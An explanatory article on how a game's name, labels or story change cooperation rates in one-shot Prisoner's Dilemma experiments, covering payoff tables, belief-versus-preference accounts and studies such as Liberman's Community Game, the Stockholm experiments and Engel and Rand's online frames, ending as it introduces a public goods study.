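# Framing effects on cooperation in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments run on online labour platforms

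## The game, the frames and the online platforms

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 at RAND, an American research institute, and Albert Tucker later formalized it (Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini, 2016, *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*). In the one-shot version, two strangers play once, so neither can reward or punish the other later. A player who cared only about money would defect, but in experiments a good share of players cooperate, often around half.

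The share of players who cooperate can change when the experimenter renames the game, relabels the two choices or tells a different story around them, without changing the payoffs. This is a framing effect, and a frame is the words and context used to present the choices and payoffs to players. The usual measure is the cooperation rate, the percentage of participants who cooperate. Differences between rates are given in percentage points, so a rise from 40 to 50 per cent is a rise of 10 points.

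### The game in cents

Engel and Rand (2014), in *What does "clean" really mean?*, paid American online workers according to the table below, which is a good standard case. In each cell, the first sum goes to Player 1 and the second to Player 2.

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | $0.20, $0.20 | $0.00, $0.28 |
| **Player 1 defects** | $0.28, $0.00 | $0.08, $0.08 |

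If Player 2 cooperates, Player 1 earns 20 cents by cooperating and 28 by defecting. If Player 2 defects, Player 1 earns nothing by cooperating and 8 cents by defecting. Defection pays 8 cents more in both cases, so it is the dominant choice.

By cooperating, Player 1 also raises Player 2's earnings by 20 cents, from 0 to 20 if Player 2 cooperates and from 8 to 28 if Player 2 defects. Cooperating therefore means giving up 8 cents so that a stranger gets 20, a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) of 2.5. Two cooperators earn 40 cents between them, a cooperator and a defector earn 28, and two defectors earn 16.

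Any four payoffs make a Prisoner's Dilemma if a lone defector earns the most, each of two cooperators the second most, each of two defectors the third most, and a lone cooperator the least. Many researchers also require that two cooperators together earn more than a cooperator and a defector together (here 40 cents against 28). *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma* (Gächter, Lee and colleagues, 2024) covers only games that meet both conditions.

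The same game is also commonly presented without a table. Each player receives 8 cents and can keep the money or give it to the other player, and the experimenter multiplies any money given by 2.5. If both keep, each ends with 8 cents. If both give, each ends with 20. If only one gives, the giver ends with nothing and the other player with 28 (8 plus 20). These payoffs match the four cells of the table.

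Some experiments with this transfer version let players give any part of their money. Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014), in *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, gave 308 online workers 10 cents each, on top of a 35-cent fee, and multiplied transfers by 2, 3, 4, 5 or 10, with one multiplier per person. Just over half (52.3 per cent) gave everything, 22.4 per cent gave nothing and 19.2 per cent gave exactly half. With higher multipliers, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but the share who gave half did not change. This is odd because half is not a fair split in this game, where 5 cents sent at a multiplier of 4 arrives as 20. When asked for their reasons, 24 per cent of those who gave half wrote about fairness, and others expected their partner to send half or had no idea what the partner would do. People seem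 to use rules of thumb as well as arithmetic in this game, so its wording could affect their choices.

### Why the words should not matter

The name is irrelevant to a player who cares only about money, because defection earns 8 cents more whatever the name.

The game's name should also make no difference to many people who care about others. A player might value each cent the stranger receives at some fraction *w* of a cent of their own. Cooperating costs this player 8 cents and gives them satisfaction worth 20 × *w* cents, so they cooperate if *w* is above 0.4 and defect if it is below, whatever the game is called. Capraro, Halpern and Perc (2022), in *From outcome-based to language-based preferences*, call such preferences outcome-based, meaning that a person's satisfaction depends only on who is involved and how much money each of them gets. They add that these preferences still fail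 to explain the experimental evidence under other decision rules, such as minimising regret.

There is a gap in the argument, though, and it matters for nearly every experiment on the subject. Some outcome-based players need to guess what the other player will do. Charness and colleagues write down the condition. Let *q* be the player's belief, the probability they give to the other cooperating. Let *g* be the satisfaction the player gains by cooperating instead of defecting when the other cooperates, and *h* the satisfaction lost by cooperating instead of defecting when the other defects. The player cooperates if

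*q* × *g* > (1 − *q*) × *h*.

Some players dislike unequal results. Suppose one of them subtracts half of any gap between the two earnings from their own. In the standard table, mutual cooperation is worth 20 to this person and mutual defection 8. Defecting on a cooperator is worth 28 − 14 = 14, and cooperating with a defector is worth 0 − 14 = −14. So *g* is 6 and *h* is 22, and the person cooperates if 6*q* > 22(1 − *q*), which means *q* must be above about 79 per cent. Such a player is a conditional cooperator, who wants to cooperate only if the other does. If a friendlier name for the game raised this person's belief from 70 to 85 per cent, they would switch from defecting to cooperating without any change in how they value money or equality.

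So a framing effect in the Prisoner's Dilemma does not by itself show that people have preferences about words. Capraro, Halpern and Perc list the game's sensitivity to wording among the findings that outcome-based preferences struggle to explain, and for this game that seems too quick. One would first have to rule out a change in beliefs. (For the money-minded player and for the one with a fixed *w*, beliefs drop out, since the cost is 8 cents and the benefit 20 whatever the other does.)

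Participants who expect others to cooperate are much more likely to cooperate themselves. In the laboratory experiment by Charness and colleagues, only one of the 24 participants who guessed that fewer than a tenth of the others had cooperated did so, compared with all 12 who guessed nine tenths or more. However, participants guessed after choosing, and people may well assume that others act as they do, so it is unclear whether beliefs influenced choices or choices influenced beliefs.

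### What an experimenter can change

A neutral frame labels the choices "A" and "B" and gives the payoffs without a story. Experimenters depart from it in several ways.

The lightest change is to the name of the game, or game label. One group might play the "Community Game" and another the "Wall Street Game". A choice label names the options. Capraro, Halpern and Perc cite an experiment in which some players chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat" and others between "A" and "B", and the cooperation rates differed. A story changes more by giving the players a role. Engel and Rand presented the payoffs to one group as a contribution to a team, to another as joint protection against a loss, and to a third as competition between sellers setting prices in a market.

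Other frames keep the wording fairly plain but change the starting point. The transfer version above, in which players give, has an equivalent in which they take. Both players start with 20 cents, and each can take 8 cents, which costs the other 20. If neither takes, both keep 20. If only one takes, the taker ends with 28 and the other with nothing. If both take, each ends with 20 + 8 − 20 = 8. The payoffs are the same as in the standard table, but cooperating now means not taking the other player's money.

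Gain and loss frames describe the same payoff in different ways. The 8 cents from mutual defection can appear as a gain of 8, or as a loss of 20 from a starting sum of 28. In the best-known example of such framing, which is not a Prisoner's Dilemma, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, and described the results either as lives saved or as deaths. Horton, Rand and Zeckhauser (2011), in *The online laboratory*, repeated the question with 213 online workers. The programme with a certain result was chosen by 69 per cent when they were told that 200 people would be saved, and by 41 per cent when they were told that 400 would die.

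*Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects*, a paper on a group version of the dilemma, distinguishes label framing, which attaches a meaningful name, from valence framing, which presents the same information positively or negatively. The taking and losing versions are valence frames. A last kind of frame, the layout of the four outcomes, fits neither category well. The experimenter can list the outcomes in a grid, describe them in sentences, or sort them by whether the two choices match, and each layout draws attention to a different comparison.

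Adding an option changes the game itself, so it is not a framing change. In a dictator game, one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. When John List let one group of deciders give up to $5, about 70 per cent gave something. When he let another group either give money or take a dollar, the most common choice was to give nothing. Capraro, Halpern and Perc describe this result, which, like framing effects, is hard for outcome-based theories to explain.

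### How a study runs online

An online labour platform is a website where people earn money for short tasks. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) was for years the usual one for these experiments. Amazon launched it in 2005, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026), and Amazon's *Mechanical Turk is no longer available* (2026) gives 30 September 2026 as the date of its permanent closure. Prolific, a platform built around research studies, still operates.

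The researcher first posts an advertisement among the platform's ordinary jobs. Horton and colleagues advise using a general description that is true of every version of the experiment, so that people do not sign up for one frame and avoid another. The advertisement states a fixed fee and mentions a possible bonus. Once a worker accepts, the researcher randomly assigns them a frame. Because the payoffs are the same and the groups differ only by chance, any difference in cooperation beyond chance must come from the words.

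The worker then reads the instructions on a web page and answers a few comprehension questions about the payoffs. Engel and Rand asked which choice by the participant, and which by the partner, would earn each of them the most. Horton and colleagues asked five questions, the last about the bonus a player gets for defecting against a cooperator. After these questions, the worker makes the single choice, often followed by questions about beliefs, age, sex and education.

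The researcher usually pairs participants' choices afterwards and works out the bonuses from the payoff table, so nobody has to wait for a partner. Live matching is possible, but when Gächter and colleagues paired people in real time for a session of eight games, 24 per cent of the MTurk participants dropped out before the end. Matching afterwards avoids much of this dropout.

In Engel and Rand's experiment, participants who faced the standard table received a 50-cent fee and an average of 16 cents from the game, so the game provided about a quarter of their pay. On Prolific, the fixed reward must be at least $8 (£6) an hour, not counting bonuses. Researchers pay bonuses by uploading a list of submissions with an amount for each, so participants in the same study can earn different sums.

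In a laboratory, the experimenter can read the instructions aloud so that all participants know the others have heard them. Online, as Horton and colleagues point out, participants have to trust that others read the same text. If a frame works by changing what players expect of each other, it may have less effect on people who are unsure that the other player saw it, but the experiments rarely measure this uncertainty.

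Researchers also differ over what to do with people who fail the check, and the choice affects the results. Capraro, Jordan and Rand excluded them before the game. Engel and Rand kept the 39.3 per cent who got at least one question wrong, then repeated the analysis without them. Prolific's *Why do you need checks in your study?* requires researchers to put the check at the start, keep the instructions in view and allow at least two attempts. Researchers must ask people who fail twice to leave the study, and may not reject their work.

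Participants who misunderstand the game tend to cooperate more. In Engel and Rand's data, the odds of cooperating were about twice as high among those who had failed a comprehension question. In the neutral game that Horton and colleagues ran on MTurk, where cooperating cost 30 cents and gave the other player 70, 47 per cent of 155 workers cooperated. The rate was 39 per cent among the 74 who answered all five questions correctly, which implies about 54 per cent among the rest. If a framing study tests comprehension after presenting the frame, and one wording makes the payoffs harder to follow, excluding everyone who failed leaves two groups that are no longer comparable.

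### How many people cooperate online

*Women are slightly more cooperative than men* (Capraro, 2018) provides the largest single body of evidence on the usual level of cooperation. It pools all 31 one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma studies that Valerio Capraro's research group had run on MTurk since 2013, with 10,951 choices by people living in the United States. All the studies used the transfer version of the game, with stakes between 10 and 50 cents and multipliers from 1.1 to 10. About a third of the choices came from people who had already taken part in an earlier study, so Capraro kept only each person's first choice, which left 7,322.

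In the studies Capraro pooled, women cooperated at 49.7 per cent and men at 45.2 per cent. Some of the studies allowed partial transfers, and Capraro counted a person who sent half the money as half a cooperator, so these figures are not exactly the share of people who cooperated. The studies also used different treatments and multipliers. Everyone in the pool had passed four comprehension questions. The rates would probably have been higher without that filter, because people who fail such questions tend to cooperate more.

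Payoffs affect the cooperation rate considerably. Gächter and colleagues had 1,609 MTurk workers each play one game with neutral labels and one of eight payoff tables, and cooperation rates ranged from 47 to 64 per cent. In the laboratory, Charness and colleagues raised the reward for mutual cooperation from $3 to $6 while holding the other payoffs fixed, and cooperation rose from 23 to 60 per cent. Two frames are therefore comparable only on the same payoff table, and a difference between studies with different payoffs is very weak evidence of an effect of wording.

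A cooperation rate near one half leaves room for a frame to raise or lower it, but it also makes comparisons noisy. With 100 people in each of two groups and cooperation around 50 per cent, chance alone will often produce a gap of 7 points, and a gap has to reach about 14 points to pass the usual test of statistical significance. With 1,000 people in each group, the threshold falls to a little over 4 points, roughly the difference between women and men in Capraro's pool.

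## The Community Game and the Wall Street Game

Online experiments on how a game's name affects cooperation build on *The Name of the Game* (2004), a laboratory study by the psychologists Varda Liberman, Steven Samuels and Lee Ross. The three gave two groups the same Prisoner's Dilemma, calling it the Community Game for one and the Wall Street Game for the other. The Community Game group cooperated far more often. The results had circulated among researchers since the early 1990s.

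Earlier experimenters had used stronger manipulations. In 1958 Morton Deutsch tried to make players feel cooperative or individualistic before they chose. Mollerstrom's Harvard dissertation, *Essays in Behavioral and Experimental Economics* (2013), quotes his instructions. Players in the cooperative group read "You're interested in your partner's welfare as well as in your own", while the individualistic group read that "your only motivation should be to win as much money as you can". The groups behaved differently, as one might expect from instructions that come close to telling people what to do. Eiser and Bhavnani (1974) used a story and found more cooperation when the game represented an international negotiation than when it represented a business deal. Liberman and colleagues changed only the game's name.

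### Students, pilots and the people who knew them

The first sample consisted of 48 male students at Stanford and the second of 40 trainee pilots in Israel, who played in Hebrew under the names Kommuna Game and Bursa Game (the bursa is the stock exchange). Liberman and colleagues also collected the players' reputations, to compare the effect of the game's name with the effect of character. Resident assistants, who look after student dormitories, judged which Stanford students would probably cooperate and which would probably defect, and flight instructors did the same for the trainees. Half of each sample then played seven rounds under one name, and half under the other.

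According to *Paper* (2012), a blog post that summarises the study, reputation ratings did not predict who would cooperate. First-round cooperation was higher under the community name by 30 to 40 percentage points or more in both samples. Cooperation then fell under both names as players answered defection with defection, but it stayed higher under the community name.

With only 24 players under each name, a gap has to reach about 28 percentage points to pass the usual test of significance. A gap of 30 to 40 points passes by a small margin, and the true effect could be much smaller than the measured one. The similar gap in a second sample, from another country and in another language, is stronger evidence for the result.

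Mollerstrom reports that the flight instructors, who knew the players, predicted about as much cooperation under one name as under the other, and that a further group of students, who had not played, also failed to predict the large difference. According to the blog post, the raters moved their estimates by 15 to 20 points, perhaps half the real gap, when the researchers pointed out the change of name. The trainees predicted better than their instructors, and on average expected more cooperation from each other in the Kommuna Game than in the Bursa Game.

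So the name changed players' beliefs. But trainees who expected their partner to cooperate in the first round were fairly likely to cooperate themselves in the Kommuna Game, and not in the Bursa Game. In a one-shot game this would be good evidence that the name had changed what people wanted, since players with the same belief made different choices. In a game of seven rounds, as Mollerstrom points out, it might only reflect different expectations about the later rounds.

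### Why seven rounds are a problem

Only the first round resembles a one-shot game, and only loosely, because in a longer game even a player who cares only about money can have good reason to cooperate at the start.

In each round of the standard game, both players earn 20 cents if they cooperate and 8 cents if they defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 28 cents and the other player earns nothing. Over seven rounds against a partner who plays tit for tat (cooperating first, then copying the other player's last move), a player who always defects earns 76 cents, 28 in the first round and 8 in each of the other six. A player who cooperates for six rounds and defects in the last earns 148 cents. Against a partner who always defects, a player who cooperates in the first round and defects afterwards earns 48 cents, compared with 56 for defecting from the start.

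Trying cooperation therefore gains 72 cents against a tit-for-tat player and loses 8 against the other kind of partner. A purely selfish player should try it if the chance of meeting a tit-for-tat player is above one in ten. If a friendlier name raised that player's estimate of the chance from 5 to 15 per cent, the player would switch from defecting to cooperating in the first round. Liberman's first-round figures could include some of this selfish cooperation, so they are weak evidence of how large the effect would be between strangers who meet once.

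### What a friendlier name could change

Mollerstrom and three co-authors, Tore Ellingsen, Magnus Johannesson and Sara Munkhammar, took the name into the one-shot game in work published in 2012, which also forms a chapter of her dissertation. They wanted to know why the name matters, and considered three explanations. The name Community Game might make people want to cooperate more. It might change how cooperation looks to the partner, which would affect people who like to appear generous. Or it might change only what players expect of each other. (Later researchers proposed another route, in which the name changes how far the players' interests seem to conflict.)

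Expectations matter to conditional cooperators, and guilt gives a simpler threshold in the standard table than a dislike of unequal results does. Suppose a player feels guilty about defecting on someone who cooperates, and the guilt is as bad as losing *k* cents. Defecting on a cooperator is then worth 28 − *k*, and the other three outcomes keep their value. If *q* is again the player's belief, cooperating is worth 20*q* on average. Defecting is worth *q*(28 − *k*) + 8(1 − *q*), which simplifies to 20*q* − *kq* + 8. Cooperating is at least as good if *kq* is 8 or more, which means

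*q* ≥ 8 / *k*.

With guilt of 16 cents, the player cooperates if they believe the other player's chance of cooperating is above one half. At a belief of 0.4, the player defects because defecting is worth 9.6 cents and cooperating 8. At 0.6, the player cooperates because cooperating is worth 12 cents and defecting 10.4. A name that raises the belief from 0.4 to 0.6 therefore changes the choice, even though the player's guilt about defecting on a cooperator stays the same.

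The same shift in belief does not change many other people's choices. Anyone whose guilt is worth less than 8 cents defects whatever they believe. Only people whose guilt is worth between about 13 and 20 cents have a threshold between 0.4 and 0.6. The size of a label effect therefore depends on both how far the name shifts beliefs and how many such people are in the sample, so there is no reason to expect the same effect in every group of participants.

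Two players who each feel 16 cents of guilt no longer face a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each does better by matching the other. If the other cooperates, cooperating is worth 20 cents and defecting 12. If the other defects, defecting is worth 8 cents and cooperating nothing. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable, so each player has to guess what the other will do, and the game's name can help with the guess. *The Framing of Games and the Psychology of Strategic Choice* (Dufwenberg, Gächter and Hennig-Schmidt, 2006) gives a simple example of a game with one stable outcome that pays each player 7 and another that pays each player 9. Which outcome the players settle on might well depend on whether the game is called "The let's get 7 game" or "The let's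 get 9 game".

In a sequential version of the game, one player moves first and the other sees that choice before moving. A second mover who feels 16 cents of guilt and has seen cooperation gets a value of 20 from cooperating and 12 from defecting. After seeing defection, the same player gets nothing from cooperating and 8 from defecting. Neither comparison depends on the belief *q*, so the game's name cannot affect the second mover's choice by changing *q*. If the name instead raised guilt from 6 cents to 16, a second mover who has seen cooperation would switch from defecting to cooperating. Researchers can therefore use sequential play to distinguish a change in beliefs from a change in preferences.

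### The Stockholm experiments

The participants were first-year economics students at two Stockholm institutions, Södertörn University College and the Stockholm School of Economics. Two students in different rooms each chose once between A and B for real money. If both cooperated, each earned 50 kronor (a little under $7). If both defected, each earned 20. If only one cooperated, that student earned 5 and the other 80. Each student saw the game called either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game.

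The first experiment had 448 decision-makers. In half of it, the partner was another student who also made a choice. In the other half, a computer chose for the partner. The instructions explained that the computer would imitate how people behaved when they played each other, and that its earnings would go to a person in another room who knew nothing about the game.

| Who chose for the other side | Stock Market Game | Community Game | Difference |
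|---|---|---|---|
| Another student | 26.4% | 44.9% | 18.5 points |
| A computer | 26.8% | 28.7% | 1.9 points |

So the game's name affects how often strangers cooperate in a one-shot game with money at stake. The effect was about 20 points at Södertörn and 14 at the School of Economics, roughly half the size of the first-round gaps in Liberman's study. Students at the School of Economics cooperated less than those at Södertörn under either name.

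The effect almost vanished when the other player was a computer, but the evidence that it was smaller in that case is only moderate. Mollerstrom reports a one-sided p-value of 0.028 for the comparison of the two gaps, and the usual two-sided test would give about 0.056.

The result counts against the idea that the community name simply makes people kinder, because kinder people should also be kinder when a computer chooses for the other person. But the name may not have that effect in a game against a computer, which hardly feels like a community whatever its title.

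But the result also fits poorly with the guilt calculation above. The computer copied human players, who cooperated more under the community name, so a student who worked this out had the same reason as before to expect cooperation. If guilt depends only on who ends up with what, the name should have made the same difference. It seems to matter that the partner chose to cooperate. Mollerstrom and her co-authors prefer a model in which some people care about the other player's money only if they are not behind and they think the other player is not selfish. For such a person who values a deserving partner's money as highly as their own, cooperating with a human partner is worthwhile in the kronor game if at least half of all players are of the same kind. With a computer in between, the share has to exceed four fifths, because some of the money from mutual cooperation would go to selfish people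 and some of the people who lost out from a defection would have deserved better.

The second experiment tested whether students cooperate under the community name in order to look good. This time the person who received the computer's earnings read the instructions and afterwards learned what the student had chosen. If appearances explained the effect, it should have returned. Among 137 students at the School of Economics it did not, and the small difference was in the opposite direction. The instructions also now told students that the computer would choose as if by tossing a coin, which gave everyone good reason to believe that the chance of cooperation was one half under either name. The experiment therefore also tested whether the name matters when that belief is fixed, and the community name did not increase cooperation.

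In the third experiment, with 272 students, one player moved first. The second player chose one response to cooperation and one to defection, and the first player's move determined which counted. First movers cooperated more than students had in the simultaneous game, but at about the same rate under both names. Second movers' responses to cooperation were also almost identical under the two names, as the belief account predicts.

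The sequential result is uncertain because the groups were small. The 272 students were split across two roles and two names, leaving about 68 in each group, and the margin of error on a difference between groups of that size can be as wide as 17 points either way. The label effect at the same school in the first experiment was 14 points, so the sequential result is consistent with no effect but does not quite exclude one as large as the original. The students also came from different years, 2006 and 2007 for the first experiment and September 2009 for the sequential one. By then, the financial crisis may have changed how the words "stock market" sounded to young economists. Mollerstrom raises this possibility herself and asks for a single study that compares simultaneous and sequential play directly.

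The kronor table also differs from the standard one in a way that makes the results harder to interpret. Cooperating with a cooperator costs 30 kronor and gives the other player 45, while cooperating with a defector costs 15 and gives the other player 60. A plain altruist who values the partner's kronor at half their own would therefore cooperate only when expecting defection. If a friendlier name led this person to expect cooperation, it would give them a reason to defect. In the standard table, cooperating always costs 8 and gives 20, so a plain altruist's choice doesn't depend on what they expect the partner to do.

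### Games in which only one person decides

The dictator game goes further than sequential play because the decider has no move to predict. If the word "community" made people more generous, they should give more in this game. Mollerstrom mentions that the group's data showed no such effect.

The full study, published in 2013, had three experiments. The first used a flier to recruit people for in-person sessions, and the other two ran on MTurk, where workers earned a fee of 20 or 50 cents and a bonus of up to a dollar. Changing the game's name had no detectable effect on the amounts given in any of the experiments. One of the MTurk experiments also changed the labels on the options, again with no detectable effect. *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, by Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz, found the same contrast between the two games using give and take frames.

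Wording can still matter in a dictator game when it changes more than a title. *Mine, Ours or Yours?* compares three standard sets of instructions in a classroom. People gave away 52 per cent on average when the instructions led them to see the task as distributing money, and 35 per cent when they saw it as a matter of generosity. The instructions seem to have changed people's idea of who was entitled to the money. Chang, Chen and Krupka (2019) also used dictator games, in the laboratory, and argue in *Rhetoric matters* that a frame calls up a social norm, which then guides the choice.

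Players can follow a norm of this kind without guessing the other player's move, so this explanation competes with the belief account. Both may be right about different manipulations. Players may learn little from a title about who owns the money or what a decent person would do, while they can learn a lot about both from a full set of instructions. But if "Community Game" alone had evoked a strong norm of cooperation, it would probably have had some effect on the Stockholm second movers.

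### What the belief account leaves open

Mollerstrom and her co-authors did not ask participants what they expected, because asking before the choice can change it and asking afterwards invites people to justify what they did. The Stockholm evidence for the role of beliefs is therefore indirect, and comes from situations in which the game's name no longer affected cooperation.

Dufwenberg and colleagues point out that people may also care about what others expect of them. They imagine a dictator with $1,000 who hates to let others down. In "The let's split a grand game" the dictator thinks the recipient is counting on half, and gives half. In "The German tipping game" the dictator thinks the recipient is counting on small change, and gives that. The name changes the choice by changing the dictator's belief, even though the recipient has no move. Similarly, a second mover in a Prisoner's Dilemma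 could know what the first mover did but have to guess what the first mover hopes for in return. A name could therefore still shift a belief in sequential play. The absence of label effects in dictator games suggests that names do not affect choices much in this way, but it does not rule out such an effect.

Second movers may also interpret the first mover's choice differently depending on the game's name. Cooperating in the Stock Market Game may seem especially kind because the name does not encourage it. Second movers who reward kindness would then cooperate more under that name, while others might cooperate more under the community name because they like the word, and the two effects could cancel out. Mollerstrom replies that in that case first movers should have behaved differently under the two names, and they did not, but this evidence comes from the same small groups.

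Experiments on group contributions, in which each person decides how much to pay into a common pot, suggest that the effect of a game's name depends on what the name means to participants. When Dufwenberg and colleagues varied the name of such a game and whether its wording described giving or taking, the frames changed contributions, what people expected others to contribute, and what they thought others expected of them. The community name did not raise contributions as expected, which Mollerstrom attributes to the participants' poor opinion of their own community. *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020) reports a reversal in a repeated game in which one player moves before the other. Contributions were higher under the name Wall Street than under Community, but the difference disappeared once the analysis accounted for players' beliefs.

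That last step is less conclusive than it looks, because people may assume others think as they do. If a name makes them want to cooperate, they will also expect more cooperation from others. An analysis that holds those expectations constant will then remove the effect of the name, even though the name changed their preferences first. The same problem applies to the results from the Israeli trainees.

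*Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects* measures how much people value others' earnings and what they expect others to do in a set of group contribution games. The framing effects were mixed. Preferences and beliefs each predicted cooperation, and the frame changed how strongly they did so. This is consistent with the guilt calculation, which depends on the product of *k* and *q*. A game's name could raise the product by raising either one, but a person with a *k* of zero will not respond to any belief.

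The belief account also has to explain why players would expect a name to change behaviour if it changes nobody's preferences. The name may work purely as a signal, like a landmark where two people who have lost each other both think to wait. Or players may believe, rightly or wrongly, that some of the others feel differently about a community than about a stock market. Mollerstrom accepts that the beliefs could involve a notion of this sort, in which case the account still includes preferences that depend on the name, as something players attribute to each other.

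The economist Ernst Fehr suggested a more direct test to the Stockholm group: telling players how many people cooperated in an earlier round of the experiment. If everyone read the same figure and the game's name still affected cooperation, changed expectations about how many others would cooperate could not fully explain the effect.

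## One matrix described as a team, a shared danger or a market

In Stockholm every student played either the Community Game or the Stock Market Game, with no unnamed game for comparison. The gap of 18.5 points could therefore mean that "community" raised cooperation, that "stock market" lowered it, or both. Engel and Rand made the missing comparison on MTurk, where some participants read the payoffs in neutral language and the others read the same payoffs inside one of three stories.

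Engel and Rand also wanted to know how players see a neutrally worded game. They suspected that people who are given no story make one up, although economists usually treat neutral wording as the absence of a frame.

### Four descriptions and two payoff tables

The 809 participants, all Americans, each played once. They were randomly assigned to eight groups of about 100, one for each combination of four descriptions and two payoff tables. One description was neutral. In the team description, participants read that they were on a team with the other player. In the protection description, they read that the two of them could jointly protect themselves against possible losses. In the market description, they read that they were competing with the other player and setting prices.

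Half of the groups used the standard table, in which cooperating costs 8 cents and gives the other player 20 (b/c 2.5). The other half used this one:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | $0.20, $0.20 | $0.00, $0.36 |
| **Player 1 defects** | $0.36, $0.00 | $0.16, $0.16 |

Engel and Rand added a second table in case cooperation under the standard one was already so high that no wording could raise it. In the second table, cooperating costs 16 cents instead of 8 and still gives the other player 20, so b/c falls from 2.5 to 1.25. Two cooperators each earn only 4 cents more than two defectors, compared with 12 in the standard table. Someone who values a stranger's cents at a fraction *w* of their own cooperates only if *w* is above 0.8, up from 0.4. A player who would feel *k* cents of guilt about defecting on a cooperator must believe the other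 will cooperate with a probability of at least 16/*k*, up from 8/*k*, so a person with 16 cents of guilt cooperates only if certain that the other will.

### The cooperation rates

The paper plots the cooperation rates in a chart, but they can be calculated more exactly from its logistic regression, which adds up effects on the logarithm of the odds of cooperating. For the neutral description with the standard table, that logarithm is the constant, 1.059. The odds are e^1.059, or 2.88 cooperators for every defector, which gives a rate of 2.88 / 3.88, or 74 per cent. The market description subtracts 0.766, which leaves 0.293, odds of 1.34 and a rate of 57 per cent. All eight rates calculated this way correspond to whole numbers of people (75 of 101 and 59 of 103 in these two groups), which is a good check on the method.

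| Description | b/c 2.5 | b/c 1.25 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 74% | 54% | 21 points |
| Team | 73% | 48% | 25 points |
| Protection | 77% | 39% | 38 points |
| Market | 57% | 39% | 19 points |

(The falls come from the unrounded rates.)

The market story lowered cooperation by 17 points with the standard table (p = 0.011) and by 15 with the other (p = 0.034). Both gaps are significant at the 5% level, but neither would be after a strict correction for the six comparisons with the neutral groups. Combined, they put cooperation under the market story about 16 points below neutral, with a margin of error of roughly 10 points either way. The result seems solid because cooperation fell with both tables, and chance alone would produce a combined gap that large about once in a thousand experiments.

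The team story did not raise cooperation with either table. Cooperation was 1 point lower than in the neutral version with the first table and 5 or 6 points lower with the second, and neither difference was close to significant.

With the standard table, the protection story produced as much cooperation as neutral wording, but with the other table it produced as little as the market story (39 of 101 participants cooperated under each story, p = 0.034 against neutral). Engel and Rand suggest that talk of losses makes people more sensitive to a fall in other people's cooperation. That may be so, but the evidence that the protection story's effect differed between the two tables is significant only at the 10 per cent level. Another possibility is that players have very little to protect when mutual cooperation pays just 4 cents more than mutual defection.

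### Leaving out the people who failed the check

The 39.3 per cent of participants who failed a comprehension question cooperated more than the rest. If failures had been much more common in the neutral groups than in the market groups, confusion could have produced the gap in cooperation between them. When Engel and Rand added a term for failure to the regression, the estimated effect of the market story changed only from −0.70 to −0.73 on the logarithmic scale, so confusion does not explain the gap.

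They also dropped everyone who had failed the comprehension check, which left about 490 people, or about 60 per group. The market gaps became more significant (p = 0.007 and p = 0.019) even though the groups were smaller, so the gaps must have grown. If failures were spread evenly over the eight groups, the market gaps were now a little over 20 points. The protection gap was no longer significant.

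People cooperated less under the team description than under neutral wording at the lower benefit-to-cost ratio. The p-value was 0.09, which by the same rough estimate means a gap of about 15 points. Engel and Rand still conclude that people read the neutral game as a cooperative one. The difference could easily be chance, but it casts some doubt on calling the neutral and team descriptions equivalent, since the people who best understood the game may have cooperated less when they read that they were on a team.

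### Does a neutral game look like teamwork?

Engel and Rand start from how people handle incomplete information. They cite work by Pennington and Hastie on jurors, who turn evidence into a story before they reach a verdict. A participant given only a payoff table has to do something similar, because a conditional cooperator needs some idea of what sort of person the partner is before choosing, and the table does not provide it. Cooperation under neutral wording matched cooperation under the team story and was well above cooperation under the market story, so they infer that people by default supply a story about working together.

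They offer the social heuristics hypothesis as an explanation. According to this hypothesis, people mostly deal in daily life with others they will meet again, so cooperation tends to benefit them and becomes a habit. They then carry that habit into games with strangers, where it does not benefit them. The evidence cited includes experiments in which people cooperated more under time pressure.

Equal cooperation rates under neutral and team wording do not establish that neutral wording is cooperative by default. The rates would also be equal if neutral wording suggested no frame at all and the team wording was too weak to affect choices. "You are on a team with the other player" means little when the other player is a stranger on a website. Engel and Rand accept in a footnote that stronger or more emotional wording might still raise cooperation above the neutral level, though they expect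 it would also widen the gap with the competitive frame. If it did raise cooperation, neutral wording would fall between the team and competitive frames, and the claim that it is cooperative by default would be much weaker.

The market story may also have changed more than the sense of competition. Cooperation on price between two sellers is usually called collusion, and it makes customers pay more. Some participants may have defected because they thought undercutting a rival was the right way to run a shop. A race or a chess match would suggest competition without that meaning, but the market was the only competitive story in the experiment.

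The sample size also limits the conclusion. Engel and Rand calculate that each comparison had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 0.39 standard deviations, which here means 15 to 20 percentage points. To produce a difference that large, the team story would have had to raise cooperation from 74 to about 89 per cent. Pooling the two tables gives a somewhat narrower range for the team story's true effect, from about 13 points below neutral to 6 above, so a large increase is unlikely but a small one is quite possible.

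Engel and Rand asked participants about their beliefs after the game but left the analysis out of the paper for lack of space. It is therefore unclear whether the market story made people expect less cooperation or want to cooperate less.

### Asking people what the game reminds them of

Eriksson and Strimling (2014), in *Spontaneous associations and label framing have similar effects in the public goods game*, asked participants directly what the game brought to mind. Their five studies, with almost 1,200 American MTurk workers, used a group version of the dilemma. Each of four players has 100 units and decides how many to put into a common pot, which is doubled and shared equally. Each unit contributed returns half a unit to every player, including the contributor, so each player earns most by keeping everything, but the group earns most if everyone contributes everything.

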